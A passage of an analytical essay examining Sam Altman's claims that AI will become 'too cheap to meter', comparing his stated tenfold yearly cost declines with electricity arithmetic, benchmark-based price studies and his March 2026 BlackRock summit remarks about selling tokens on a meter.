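In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, Altman put a rate on the decline. He wrote that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months, and that lower prices lead to much more use. His evidence was one comparison between two OpenAI models, GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024, over which he said the price per token fell about 150-fold. At a tenfold yearly decline, the price would have fallen only about 20-fold in those 16 months. That rate is still far faster than Moore's law, which Altman gave this time as a doubling every 18 months. Over five years, a tenfold yearly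 decline would make AI 100,000 times cheaper, while Moore's law would make computing about 10 times cheaper.

The other two observations concern spending. One is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each further step in intelligence multiplies the resources needed. Suppose, for illustration, that each step takes ten times as much. If the cost of a given level falls tenfold a year, a customer who stays at that level pays a tenth as much next year, while one who moves up a step each year keeps paying the same. AI could then become too cheap to meter for anyone content with an old model, while the newest models stayed expensive.

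The remaining observation is that the economic value of intelligence rises much faster than intelligence itself, so Altman saw no reason for "exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future". He was therefore promising rapidly falling prices and arguing for spending more and more money in the same essay. The two are compatible if use grows faster than prices fall, or if customers keep moving up to better models. In either case, customers' total spending on AI has to grow even as each token gets cheaper.

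Altman was still undecided about how everyone would get access. He mentioned giving people a "compute budget", much like his idea from the podcast, but also saw many ways in which "relentlessly driving the cost of intelligence as low as possible" would be enough. By 2035, he wrote, anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone in 2025 combined.

Four months later, Altman wrote more confidently in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025) that "intelligence too cheap to meter is well within grasp". He acknowledged that this might sound crazy, but replied that a description of 2025 would have sounded crazier to people in 2020 than his predictions about 2030 did now. This shows that people can underestimate progress in AI, but it is weaker evidence about cost, because since 2020 people have mostly been surprised by what the models could do.

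On 22 July 2025 he went further, at a Federal Reserve conference on bank regulation in Washington. "It does in fact look like we're about to deliver" on the phrase, he said, according to Lichtenberg (2025) in the Fortune article *'Intelligence too cheap to meter' is AI's next frontier, Sam Altman says*. The first of his two grounds was that OpenAI had cut the cost of "each unit of intelligence" more than tenfold a year for five years. In February he had put the rate at "about" tenfold a year and supported it with an example covering less than a year and a half. The new claim gave a higher rate and went back to 2020, around the time OpenAI first sold access to its models. He did not define a unit of intelligence, and its cost is harder to check than the price of a given model.

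His second reason was a coding task that would once have taken an expert days. AI had finished it in five minutes for "less than a dollar's worth of compute tokens". That is far less than a programmer would be paid, but Altman knew the price only because somebody had counted the tokens. A company that ran 10,000 such tasks a month could owe several thousand dollars and would want to see the token count.

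In 14 months, Altman went from not knowing when AI would be too cheap to meter to saying that OpenAI was about to deliver it. He never said how low the price would have to be or whether use would still be metered, so it's hard to say what would have proved him wrong.

### Would AI end up costing as much as its electricity?

*The Gentle Singularity* also contains Altman's most specific claim about the eventual price of AI. He wrote that, as data centre production becomes automated, "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity".

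The reasoning is the same as for the robot-built house of 2021. People build the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way. These robots then mine and refine minerals, drive trucks and run factories to produce more robots, chip plants and data centres. Once no stage needs paid labour, hardware becomes very cheap and the main remaining expense is the power to run it. This long-run claim depends on robots that did not exist in 2025. The owners of land, minerals and scarce chip designs could also keep charging for them, however few people they employed.

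Altman wrote that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours, as much as an oven uses in a little over a second. He did not explain how OpenAI had measured this or whether it included cooling. The figure is plausible, though. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, relays Jaime Sevilla's observation that it is close to the research group Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 watt-hours, which was 90% below earlier estimates.

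At an assumed price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for one query costs

0.00034 kWh × $0.10 = $0.000034

or $34,000 for a billion queries. Somebody who asked 500 questions a month would use less than 2 cents' worth. If Helion or anyone else sold power at 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, a billion queries would take $3,400 of electricity.

The largest omission is probably the chips and the building that houses them. If a data centre drawing one gigawatt costs $40 billion with its chips, an illustrative figure, and its owners want to recover that over five years with a yearly return of 10%, they must collect about $10.6 billion a year, by the formula used for the Vogtle reactors. At full power, the data centre would use $876 million of electricity a year at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than 8% of the combined cost. For the data centre to cost no more per year than its electricity,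 its price would have to fall to about $3.3 billion.

On these assumptions, the hardware adds about $410,000 per billion queries, which makes the full cost about 13 times that of the electricity. That is less than a twentieth of a cent per query, or about 22 cents a month for someone who asks 500 questions a month. The cost would be higher if the data centre stood idle for part of the day. Altman's conclusion therefore holds up quite well for ordinary chat, even though hardware in 2025 was nowhere near as cheap as his argument requires.

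The cost of training is harder to divide among queries because it is fixed. At a Stanford talk published in May 2024, the interviewer put the cost of GPT-4 at $400 million. Altman did not confirm the figure, but he agreed that the cost would keep growing with each new model, "probably" by multiples, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024). A cost of $400 million adds 0.04 cents per query if spread over a trillion queries, about as much as the hardware, and 40 cents if spread over a billion. Salaries, including those of the researchers who design the next model, are an additional cost.

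An average chat query is also a poor guide to how much electricity an agent uses. An agent that made 10,000 calls to a model in a day, each using as much electricity as the average query, would use 3.4 kilowatt-hours, or 34 cents' worth. That is more than a tenth of the daily use of a household that consumes 900 kWh a month. In *Three Observations*, Altman had asked readers to imagine a million AI software engineers. If each used this much, their electricity would cost $340,000 a day, and someone would need to track who had used it.

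If AI came to cost about as much as the electricity it uses, it would cost about as much as something that practically everyone buys on a meter. Strauss's prediction also rested on reactors, which are expensive to build and cheap to fuel, whereas Altman was describing a data centre that costs almost nothing to build and whose main expense is power. Nearly all of its cost would then depend on how much customers used it, so by the metering test a meter would be worth keeping for heavy users, though light users might not need one.

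### Abundance as construction

Low token prices are of little use to people who can't get enough tokens, and Altman had been talking about supply since at least the spring of 2024. At Stanford he said he was thinking about how to build "really big computers", which meant making more of everything involved, including energy, data centres, chips and networks. He hoped that by 2030 people would have "abundant intelligence at our fingertips", and thought the world might come to see access to a certain amount of compute as a human right. Asked about OpenAI's losses, he said he didn't care whether it burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, as long as it could pay its bills and eventually created far more value than that for society.

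Supply became the main theme in September 2025, when Altman published *Abundant Intelligence*. He wrote that with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI might work out how to cure cancer or how to give every student a personal tutor. If compute were limited, people would have to choose between the two, and "no one wants to make that choice, so let's go build". He wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He said reaching that rate would take years and need innovation at every level "from chips to power to building to robotics". The post does not mention prices or the phrase "too cheap to meter".

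Altman has said that a ChatGPT query uses 0.34 watt-hours. At that rate, one gigawatt could power about 70 billion queries a day, or roughly nine for every person alive. His plan to add a gigawatt of capacity every week makes sense only if he expected most of the demand to come from training and from heavier uses than chat, such as agents and video.

It was also large by the standard he had used at Stanford. There he had guessed that the world could generate 3,000 to 4,000 gigawatts of electricity, and said that adding 100 gigawatts for AI would not change the total much but adding 1,000 would. At a gigawatt a week, the factory would reach 100 gigawatts in about two years and 1,000 in about 19.

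Two months before the post, Altman had told the Federal Reserve conference that OpenAI was about to make intelligence too cheap to meter. In the post, he warned of a shortage that could force a choice between cancer research and education. Both could be true, since tokens can be cheap even when there aren't enough chips to serve everyone who wants them at that price. The seller then has to ration its chips or raise the price, as AOL discovered with its busy signals. Altman planned to avoid both by building more data centres. This meant raising a great deal of money, and he promised to explain the financing later in the year. He said more compute was "the literal key to increasing revenue".

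A week after the post, OpenAI launched Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos. Within days, Altman reported in *Sora update #1* (2025) that people were generating far more videos than the company had expected, many of them for very small audiences, and that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation". This is an example of what the metering test predicts, because video takes much more compute than text, and people made a lot of it for very few viewers when it was free.

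Altman expected this appetite to continue. In *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a Conversations with Tyler interview recorded on 17 October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether superintelligence might need little compute, which would make the data centres a bad investment. Altman replied that people always want more energy when it is cheaper and would treat compute the same way. He worried more that the industry might be building the wrong kind of computer and would have to replace everything but the power supply.

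In the same interview he combined the two meanings of abundance, saying that OpenAI would invest in infrastructure, chips and energy to make AI "super abundant and super cheap". When Cowen asked what one thing he would want more of to get more compute, he answered "electrons". He expected them to come from natural gas in the short term and from fusion and solar power in the long term. If AI companies are competing for scarce power, electricity may become more expensive, which complicates the idea that AI will become as cheap as electricity.

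Early in 2026, at a town hall with people who build products on AI, Altman talked about the price of finished work instead of the price of tokens. He suggested that by the end of the year, $100 to $1,000 of inference could produce software that had previously taken a team a year, according to Serious Insights' *Intelligence Too Cheap to Meter*. He called AI "massively deflationary". If the team had five people who each worked 250 days, the inference would cost 8 to 80 cents for each day of human work replaced. The coding task he had described in July 2025 cost less than a dollar and replaced "days" of an expert's work, so it was probably already in that range. On these rough numbers, he expected AI to take on much larger jobs rather than do a day's work for much less, and a customer would notice a bill of $1,000.

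## How far AI prices had fallen by March 2026

Altman's claim of a tenfold yearly decline was about the price of a given level of AI, but his evidence was the price of tokens. These two prices can move in opposite directions. The list price per token is what a provider posts on its website. The price of a fixed level of performance is the least a customer has to pay for work of a given quality from any model. A third measure, the cost per task with the best current model, is what customers pay if they always want the newest and most capable AI.

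Suppose that last year's best model cost $10 per million tokens and used 10,000 tokens on a typical task, so each task cost 10 cents. This year a small model does the same work equally well for $1 per million tokens, or 1 cent a task. The new best model costs $5 per million tokens but uses 100,000 tokens before it answers, so a task costs 50 cents. The best model's list price has halved and last year's performance costs a tenth as much, but a task with the best model costs five times as much.

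### List prices per token

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020 for $60 per million input tokens. In February 2025 Google charged 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much better model. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, reports this as a 600-fold fall, which is about fourfold a year. Du compiled 62 list prices from 2020 to 2026 by hand and added the prices of 318 models on sale on 28 March 2026 through OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models.

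The 600-fold figure compares GPT-3, OpenAI's top model of 2020, with a budget model of 2025. Input prices on OpenRouter ranged from 1 cent per million tokens to $150 for OpenAI's o1-pro, with a median of 27 cents. Comparing GPT-3 with o1-pro instead would show a 2.5-fold price increase.

Du sorts models into three tiers by their price per million input tokens. Prices of economy models, which cost less than 50 cents, halved every 1.1 years. Those of mid-tier models, at 50 cents to $5, halved every 1.55 years. Both rates are faster than Moore's law, which Du takes as a halving every two years. For flagship models, which cost more than $5, the fitted curve halves every 3.6 years but explains only 3% of the variation in prices, so it's hard to say that they followed any trend.

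These rates come to yearly falls of 47% for economy models and 36% for mid-tier ones, far short of Altman's tenfold fall. The method may partly explain the gap. Because the tiers are price bands, a kind of model that once cost $10 and now costs 40 cents moves from the flagship tier to the economy tier, and neither tier's trend captures the fall. Du also applies the bands inconsistently, since the mid-tier trend starts at about $60 and Du illustrates it with GPT-4, which cost $30. Each tier's trend is based on at most 25 prices.

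Du attributes the flagship prices to reasoning models, which arrived in late 2024 and write out long intermediate working before they answer. Du calculates that these models cost an average of 31.5 times as much per token as other models, but the four quarterly ratios behind that average range from 0.5 to 83. The lowest ratio comes from early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek offered its R1 model for 55 cents per million input tokens while OpenAI's o1 cost $15. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power, not cost. That may be right, but DeepSeek's models were also unusually cheap to run. Du reports that its V3 model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time.

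Providers seldom cut the price of a model once it is on sale. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses about 21,000 list prices for some 3,200 models and follows each model's price from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software. In the paper's November revision, prices measured this way fell by only about 7% a year. AI gets cheaper mainly because companies launch new models that offer more for the money, so a customer who never switches models saves little.

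### The price of a fixed level of performance

For an early estimate in 2025, Epoch AI looked for the cheapest model that could match an older model's score on each of six benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI models. The price per token fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year.

This method ignores the number of tokens a model needs. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but uses ten times as many, its users save nothing. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, corrected for this by working out what it cost to run each model through a whole benchmark. They took token prices from archived pages of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares models, for April 2024 to November 2025, and used the cheapest provider of each model. They then multiplied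 the prices by the number of tokens each model had used in Epoch AI's tests, and fitted this equation:

log(cost of running the benchmark) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time

The logit stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. The coefficient c gives the change in cost over time for models with the same score. The main analysis left out any model that cost more and scored lower than an earlier one, on the grounds that a careful buyer wouldn't choose it.

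| Benchmark | Yearly fall in cost, best-value models | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise these results, from their March 2026 revision, as a fall of 5-fold to 10-fold a year. The software estimate is much weaker than the other two. It uses only 13 price observations, and a figure below 1 means that costs rose, so the data are compatible with no progress at all. This is unfortunate because, of the three tests, the software test is the closest to the paid work that AI agents do. Gundlach and colleagues also dropped cases in which a model's price went up, usually because a cheap provider had stopped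 offering an old model. That makes sense for measuring technical progress, but anyone still using the old model had to pay more.

The averages combine very different rates of decline at different levels of performance. On the science questions, the cost of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. A customer with simple needs had less to gain from waiting for prices to fall, although the price was already low.

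The same paper estimates where the savings came from. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the trained file, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. On the science questions, open-weight models got 4.6 times cheaper a year, compared with 5.3 for all models. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins on closed models. This effect was much larger in mathematics, about 2.5-fold a year, but it has to end eventually because margins can't shrink forever. Hardware costs fell by about 30% a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4 in the 4.6-fold drop. The paper estimates that progress in software and model design accounts for the remaining factor of about 3.2.

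In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimated a similar decline of "very roughly" 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also cast doubt on the group's own 2025 estimate, which did not account for reasoning models and was probably inflated by developers tuning their models to the tests. In one example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to match that result. The cost fell only about threefold, because GPT-5.2 had a higher list price and each of its tokens cost nearly three times as much.

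Epoch AI published a more thorough study that September. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023 the price had fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell fastest just after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye (2026), in a summary of the study titled *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. They estimate that the price of AI fell 54 times faster than the price of electricity did in the century up to 1973, a period that includes the years in which Strauss hoped to see electricity become too cheap to meter.

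*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, by the consultancy CatalystNeuro, gives a still higher estimate. It uses Artificial Analysis's figures for cost per task and finds that a given level of AI cost about a thirtieth as much in August 2026 as a year earlier.

Zhu's November revision finds a much slower decline, with quality-adjusted prices falling by about 40% a year, which is less than twofold. The two estimates probably differ mainly because Roodman follows the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index reflects all the models on the market, including many that are poor value. Zhu also measures the price per token, so a model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer doesn't count as cheaper. Zhu's result is sensitive to how quality is measured. The September version of the paper put the decline at about 52% a year, and leaving out benchmarks whose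 questions may have leaked into training data changed that estimate by two thirds.

A customer who switches promptly to the best-value model probably saw prices fall between 5-fold and 13-fold a year. Altman's tenfold figure fairly describes that customer's experience, but not the change in the average price on offer.

None of these studies measures what AI costs the companies that sell it. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr pointed out that investors have covered large losses at AI companies, so some of the fall in prices may reflect a subsidy to users. He expected the price curve to be much flatter if it included those losses.

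### The cost of using the best model

Gundlach and colleagues also tracked the cost of running whichever model held the record on each benchmark. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, while the cost of achieving any given score fell.

The exact rates are unreliable because only five to seven models held the record on each test, but other evidence suggests that the rise was real. In late 2024, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run one version of its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Running some models through SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item on Artificial Analysis's testing budgets, reports that the expense was making it hard for startups and university labs to test reasoning models.

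Some of AI's apparent progress therefore came from spending more. On the science questions, scores at a constant cost improved only about half as fast as scores overall. The gap between the two rates was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests, where cheaper models soon matched the earlier scores of more expensive ones. In mathematics, models that cost 10 cents to run through the test matched the scores $1 models had achieved about three months earlier.

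Zhu also looked at the price per completed task across a wider range of models and could not establish that it had fallen. Reasoning models used more tokens, which offset the lower price per token.

### Was GPT-4o 150 times cheaper than GPT-4?

The 150-fold price drop Altman cited from GPT-4 to GPT-4o can easily be checked against the models' public list prices. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, according to *Higher Performance, Lower Prices*, a news item on competition between AI companies. GPT-4o cost $5 and $15 at launch. The table applies these prices to a request with 2,000 tokens of input and 500 of output.

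| Model | Input price per million | Output price per million | Cost of the request | Fall since GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | $30 | $60 | 9 cents | |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | $5 | $15 | 1.75 cents | 5-fold |
| GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | $0.15 | $0.60 | 0.06 cents | 150-fold |

The price of GPT-4o had fallen about fivefold, not 150-fold. For GPT-4o mini, the drop is exactly 150-fold with this mix of input and output, and between 100-fold and 200-fold with any other. Altman almost certainly meant GPT-4o mini and gave the wrong name.

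GPT-4o mini offered the same "level of AI" as GPT-4 by some measures but not others. It scored higher than the original GPT-4 on a coding test and in Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, OpenAI reported a score of 82% for GPT-4o mini, while Epoch AI's data give GPT-4 86%. The size of the price drop also depends on the test, as Epoch AI's table shows. By May 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash beat GPT-4 on the PhD-level science questions at less than a 250th of the price per token. The cheapest model to match GPT-4 on MMLU that month cost about a 17th as much, and the price of matching it did not fall 200-fold until Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025.

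With the name corrected, Altman's example is reasonable evidence that AI was getting cheaper very fast. It is poor evidence that prices fell tenfold a year, because the 150-fold fall was much faster than that, and the fall he actually described, from GPT-4 to GPT-4o, was about fourfold a year.

### Was GPT-5.4 1,000 times cheaper than o1?

At the BlackRock summit, Altman gave a larger number. According to Rev's transcript, he said getting "the same answer to a hard problem" had become about 1,000 times cheaper between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, its latest. He said o1 had come out 16 months earlier, or maybe a little longer ago. He didn't name the problem or say how anyone had measured the cost. He introduced the figure by remarking that people cite "whatever amazing statistic they like" about efficiency.

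A 1,000-fold fall in 16 months is a rate of nearly 180-fold a year. If Altman was counting from o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the period was 18 months and the rate was 100-fold a year. Both rates are far above the average of 13-fold a year in Roodman's study, which would give a 31-fold fall over 16 months or a 47-fold fall over 18.

It is fairer to compare Altman's claim with the price of performance that was new when o1 appeared, because prices fall fastest soon after a score is first reached. If the quarterly decline slows steadily from 66% to 32% over two years, as Roodman's figures suggest, the price of a newly reached score falls about 135-fold in 18 months. The drop Altman claimed is still about seven times larger.

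Some individual cases come close to the fall Altman described. Roodman and Bye estimate that a model in OpenAI's o3 series, released at the end of January 2025, could score 75% on the PhD-level science questions for 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question, which they calculate as a 725-fold fall. They chose a striking example for their summary, and both models are newer than the ones Altman compared, but it shows that prices can fall nearly that much for one kind of question.

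The price per token can't explain much of a 1,000-fold fall. At a thousandth of o1's price, a million input tokens would cost 1.5 cents, and in March 2026 only the very cheapest models on OpenRouter cost so little. Nearly all of the saving must have come from the model needing fewer tokens or fewer attempts:

cost per correct answer = price per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate

In a hypothetical case, the new model's tokens cost a fifth as much as o1's, it uses a tenth as many per attempt, and it always solves a problem that o1 solved once in 20 tries. The cost of solving that problem then falls by a factor of 5 × 10 × 20, or 1,000. For an easy problem that o1 always solved, the cost falls only 50-fold. The harder the problem was for o1, the larger the fall, with almost no limit for problems that o1 could hardly ever solve.

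Altman's figure is therefore believable for some hard problem, but no published evidence supports it as the typical fall from o1 to GPT-5.4. He also spoke of cost, which may have meant OpenAI's own spending on chips and electricity, a figure nobody outside the company could check.

### Why bills can rise while prices fall

A customer's bill depends on three things:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

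Suppose a company uses 100 million tokens a month at $10 per million and pays $1,000. The price then falls tenfold, to $1 per million. Meanwhile, the company switches to a reasoning model that uses five times as many tokens per task, and its staff find four times as many tasks for it. Use rises twentyfold, to 2 billion tokens, and the monthly bill doubles to $2,000. Either change alone would have left the bill below the original $1,000, at $500 with only the new model's higher token use or $400 with only the extra tasks.

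Agents use a lot of tokens partly because they typically send the model everything that has happened so far at each step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens, a 20-step task produces a record of only 20,000 tokens, but the model processes 210,000 in total. For a 40-step task, it processes 820,000, nearly four times as many. Providers discount recently processed input, often by about 90%, which reduces the added cost. Gundlach and colleagues found that even with this discount, reprocessed text made up a significant part of the cost of the software benchmark, but very little of the cost of the science questions.

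The number of tasks can grow simply because each one costs less. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If it is above 1, a lower price increases total spending. A twentyfold rise in use after a tenfold fall in price corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.3 (log 20 ÷ log 10), if the lower price caused all the extra use. CatalystNeuro expects AI to follow this pattern and compares it to the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would make Britain burn more coal.

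In the example, the price didn't cause all of the extra use. The company moved to a reasoning model because it was better, and might have done so even if prices had stayed the same. It is also hard to separate the effect of price from other causes in real data. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that daily use by OpenRouter's customers had grown from about 50 billion tokens to more than 250 billion by the spring of 2025. Prices were falling at the time, but models were also improving and developers were building new applications on them. Price was clearly not all that mattered to these customers, because the model that processed the most input was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among the most expensive on offer, even though some models were free.

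*State of AI* (2026), a later study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, describes overall demand as inelastic, meaning that use responds only weakly to price. Businesses with important work paid high prices for models they trusted, and a low price alone did not make a model popular. Hobbyists and developers with large volumes of routine work were much more sensitive to price. As capable models became cheaper, these users built them into far more places, gave them longer documents and ran them more often, and total consumption rose sharply.

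If demand is inelastic overall, cheaper tokens alone would have reduced what customers spent, and any growth in their bills came from better models and new uses. But the evidence for inelastic demand has weaknesses. Providers rarely change a model's price, so researchers, unlike the telephone companies in their trials, seldom see the same customers pay two different prices for the same thing. They have to compare different models, and the expensive ones are usually better. A customer who pays more for a better model can look indifferent to price even if she would use far more of it at half the price. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly developers who can change models easily, which not every company that buys AI can do.

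There is fairly good reason to believe Altman's claim that lower prices lead to much more use when the work is routine, but the evidence on the most capable models can't yet separate the effect of a lower price from that of a better product.

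## Altman's remarks at the BlackRock summit, 11 March 2026

Altman made the 1,000-fold claim in an interview that was mostly about why OpenAI needed more data centres. The host, BlackRock, manages about $14 trillion for investors. According to *CEOs, lawmakers look to tackle infrastructure 'bottlenecks'* (Witkowski, 2026), BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, called the summit because the data centre boom needed so much capital and skilled labour that shortages could make the United States lose its position in AI. The guests included people who could finance, power, permit or build the data centres Altman wanted, among them senators from both parties, three cabinet secretaries, union leaders and the heads of companies such as Chevron and UPS.

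The interviewer, Adebayo Ogunlesi, runs Global Infrastructure Partners, BlackRock's infrastructure investment unit. He also joined OpenAI's board in January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). On stage he used "we" for both OpenAI and BlackRock. His questions were friendly, and he didn't ask how AI could be both sold on a meter and too cheap to meter.

BlackRock's page about the summit gives the date as 11 March, but some later accounts give 13 March or late May. The May date probably comes from a clip that circulated on X on 25 May. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* embeds the clip and calls the appearance "recent", and Noqta (2026) says Altman spoke on 25 May.

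Rev's transcript begins in the middle of an answer and contains some errors. It has "01" for the model o1 and "impute supply" where The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) has "compute supply". The two statements about meters are not in doubt, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* quotes both in the same words as the transcript. Altman first stated the aim of "too cheap to meter" and described the meter in reply to a later question. The Gizmodo article reverses this order, which makes "too cheap to meter" look like an elaboration of the meter.

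*Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026) includes some predictions that are missing from the transcript. Altman said companies would very soon trust AI agents with tasks lasting days or weeks. He also thought that by late 2028 data centres might hold more cognitive capacity than all the people outside them.

### What the $110 billion was for

Two weeks before the summit, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment, with $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip maker Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Ogunlesi pointed out that this was about four times the largest public share offering ever, in which the oil company Aramco raised roughly $25 billion. He said people had asked him, "what are we spending all that money on?"

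The funding round closed at $122 billion around the end of March, but $35 billion of Amazon's share depended on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). Amazon and Nvidia also sell computing capacity or chips to OpenAI, so some of their investment was likely to come back to them as sales.

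Altman answered that the money was for infrastructure, which is very expensive and which OpenAI needs in huge amounts and must commit to "so far in advance". He said he had never seen another industry quite like it, though the utilities that ordered reactors in the late 1960s had much the same problem. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced the funding along with plans to use 5 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 3 for inference and 2 for training. At the illustrative $40 billion per gigawatt used earlier, this capacity would cost $200 billion, nearly twice the new investment. OpenAI can rent data centres and pay for them over several years, but it then owes the rent even if it has too few customers.

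Altman then said OpenAI does a lot of things "that look weird". It spends heavily on infrastructure before it has the revenue, and it had started selling advertisements, which he said might not be its most profitable option. He attributed both to a "fundamental belief in abundance of intelligence". He said one of the most important things in the future was to make intelligence "too cheap to meter", which he called "an old phrase from the energy industry that didn't quite work".

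Altman knew that the "too cheap to meter" prediction had failed, though he blamed it on an industry that had mostly disowned it in 1954. In July 2025 he had said OpenAI was "about to deliver" on the phrase. In March he was more cautious, presenting it as an aim without giving a date or price.

He said success would mean that people would "just use it for everything", a future generation would take it for granted, and everybody would have access to as many geniuses as they needed in any field. Advertising fits this aim fairly well. OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February and just over 50 million consumer subscribers, so the great majority paid nothing. Advertisements can bring in some money from those people without charging them. Two weeks after the summit, however, OpenAI was still only testing advertisements in the free and cheap versions of ChatGPT, according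 to Axios (2026).

Altman ended this answer with the obstacle that OpenAI was "always being capacity constrained", which he expected to continue unless the company changed what it was doing.

### Tokens on a meter

Ogunlesi then asked about a remark he had often heard from Altman, that compute is revenue. Altman replied that OpenAI's business, and that of every other model provider, would "look like selling tokens". Tokens from a bigger model, or from one that reasons for longer, would cost more, he said. A customer could run AI in the background all the time, or pay less and run it only when needed. Some customers might spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and "someday billions", on one valuable problem.

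OpenAI charged $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra in late 2026. At that price, $1 billion buys 20 trillion tokens, which OpenRouter's customers took about 80 days to use in the spring of 2025. No company would sell work on that scale for a flat fee.

Altman then said he saw a future in which "intelligence is a utility like electricity or water". People would "buy it from us on a meter" and use it for whatever they liked. Regulators usually control a public utility's prices and require it to serve everybody, but Altman mentioned neither. Later in the interview, though, he said that society should agree on the rules for AI through the democratic process, because decisions this large don't belong to a handful of companies.

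### The case for flooding the market

Altman went straight from the meter to an argument for building more. It runs as follows:

1. Demand for AI will keep rising steeply.
2. If OpenAI has too little compute to meet that demand, it has to turn customers away, or the price gets "really high" and AI "kind of goes to rich people", or society decides by "central planning" which uses get the limited supply.
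3. Central planning decisions of this kind "almost always go badly", and the other outcomes are bad too.
4. The best course is therefore "to just flood the market".

His evidence for the first step was partly anecdotal. He had just been to India, where he said use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, had grown about tenfold in a few months. Big companies there had asked how much capacity they could buy and for how long they could reserve it, and told him he couldn't leave the room until he agreed. OpenAI also reported that weekly Codex users had more than tripled in two months to 1.6 million. But this was demand at the prices OpenAI was charging. If investors were covering part of the cost, as Nils Lehr suggested, demand would be lower at a price that covered all of it.

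The second step is ordinary economics, and how bad a shortage gets depends on how customers respond to price. If customers want twice as many tokens as OpenAI can supply at today's price, and the elasticity of demand is 1.3, as in the earlier example of a growing bill, the price has to rise by about 70% to bring demand down to supply. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price has to quadruple. *State of AI* finds that overall demand is inelastic, which strengthens Altman's warning about the rich.

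OpenAI, rather than society, was already making the "this and not that" decisions Altman objected to. On 24 March, it announced that it would shut down Sora, its video app. Axios linked the decision to rising demand for compute and a turn towards coding and business customers. The app also carried legal and reputational risks, so the compute shortage was not the only reason.

The last step is harder to accept, because what is good for buyers may not be good for OpenAI. As long as customers are queuing, OpenAI can double its revenue by doubling its capacity and selling the extra tokens at the old price. In that sense, compute is revenue. Once the queue is gone, OpenAI has to cut the price to sell more. With an elasticity of 1.3, selling twice as many tokens takes a price cut of about 41% and raises revenue by 17%. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price has to fall by 75% and revenue halves.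 So if demand is inelastic, a glut is better than a shortage for customers but worse for OpenAI. Altman's plan pays only if demand at any given price keeps growing about as fast as supply, and he has to commit to the data centres before he knows whether it will.

At the same event, Fink said he was sure there would be "one or two bankruptcies" among large AI companies, though losing to China worried him more than overspending, according to Semafor's *BlackRock CEO Fink predicts AI 'bankruptcies'* (2026). Customers might benefit from a bankruptcy, since a new owner who bought the data centres cheaply could sell tokens for less.

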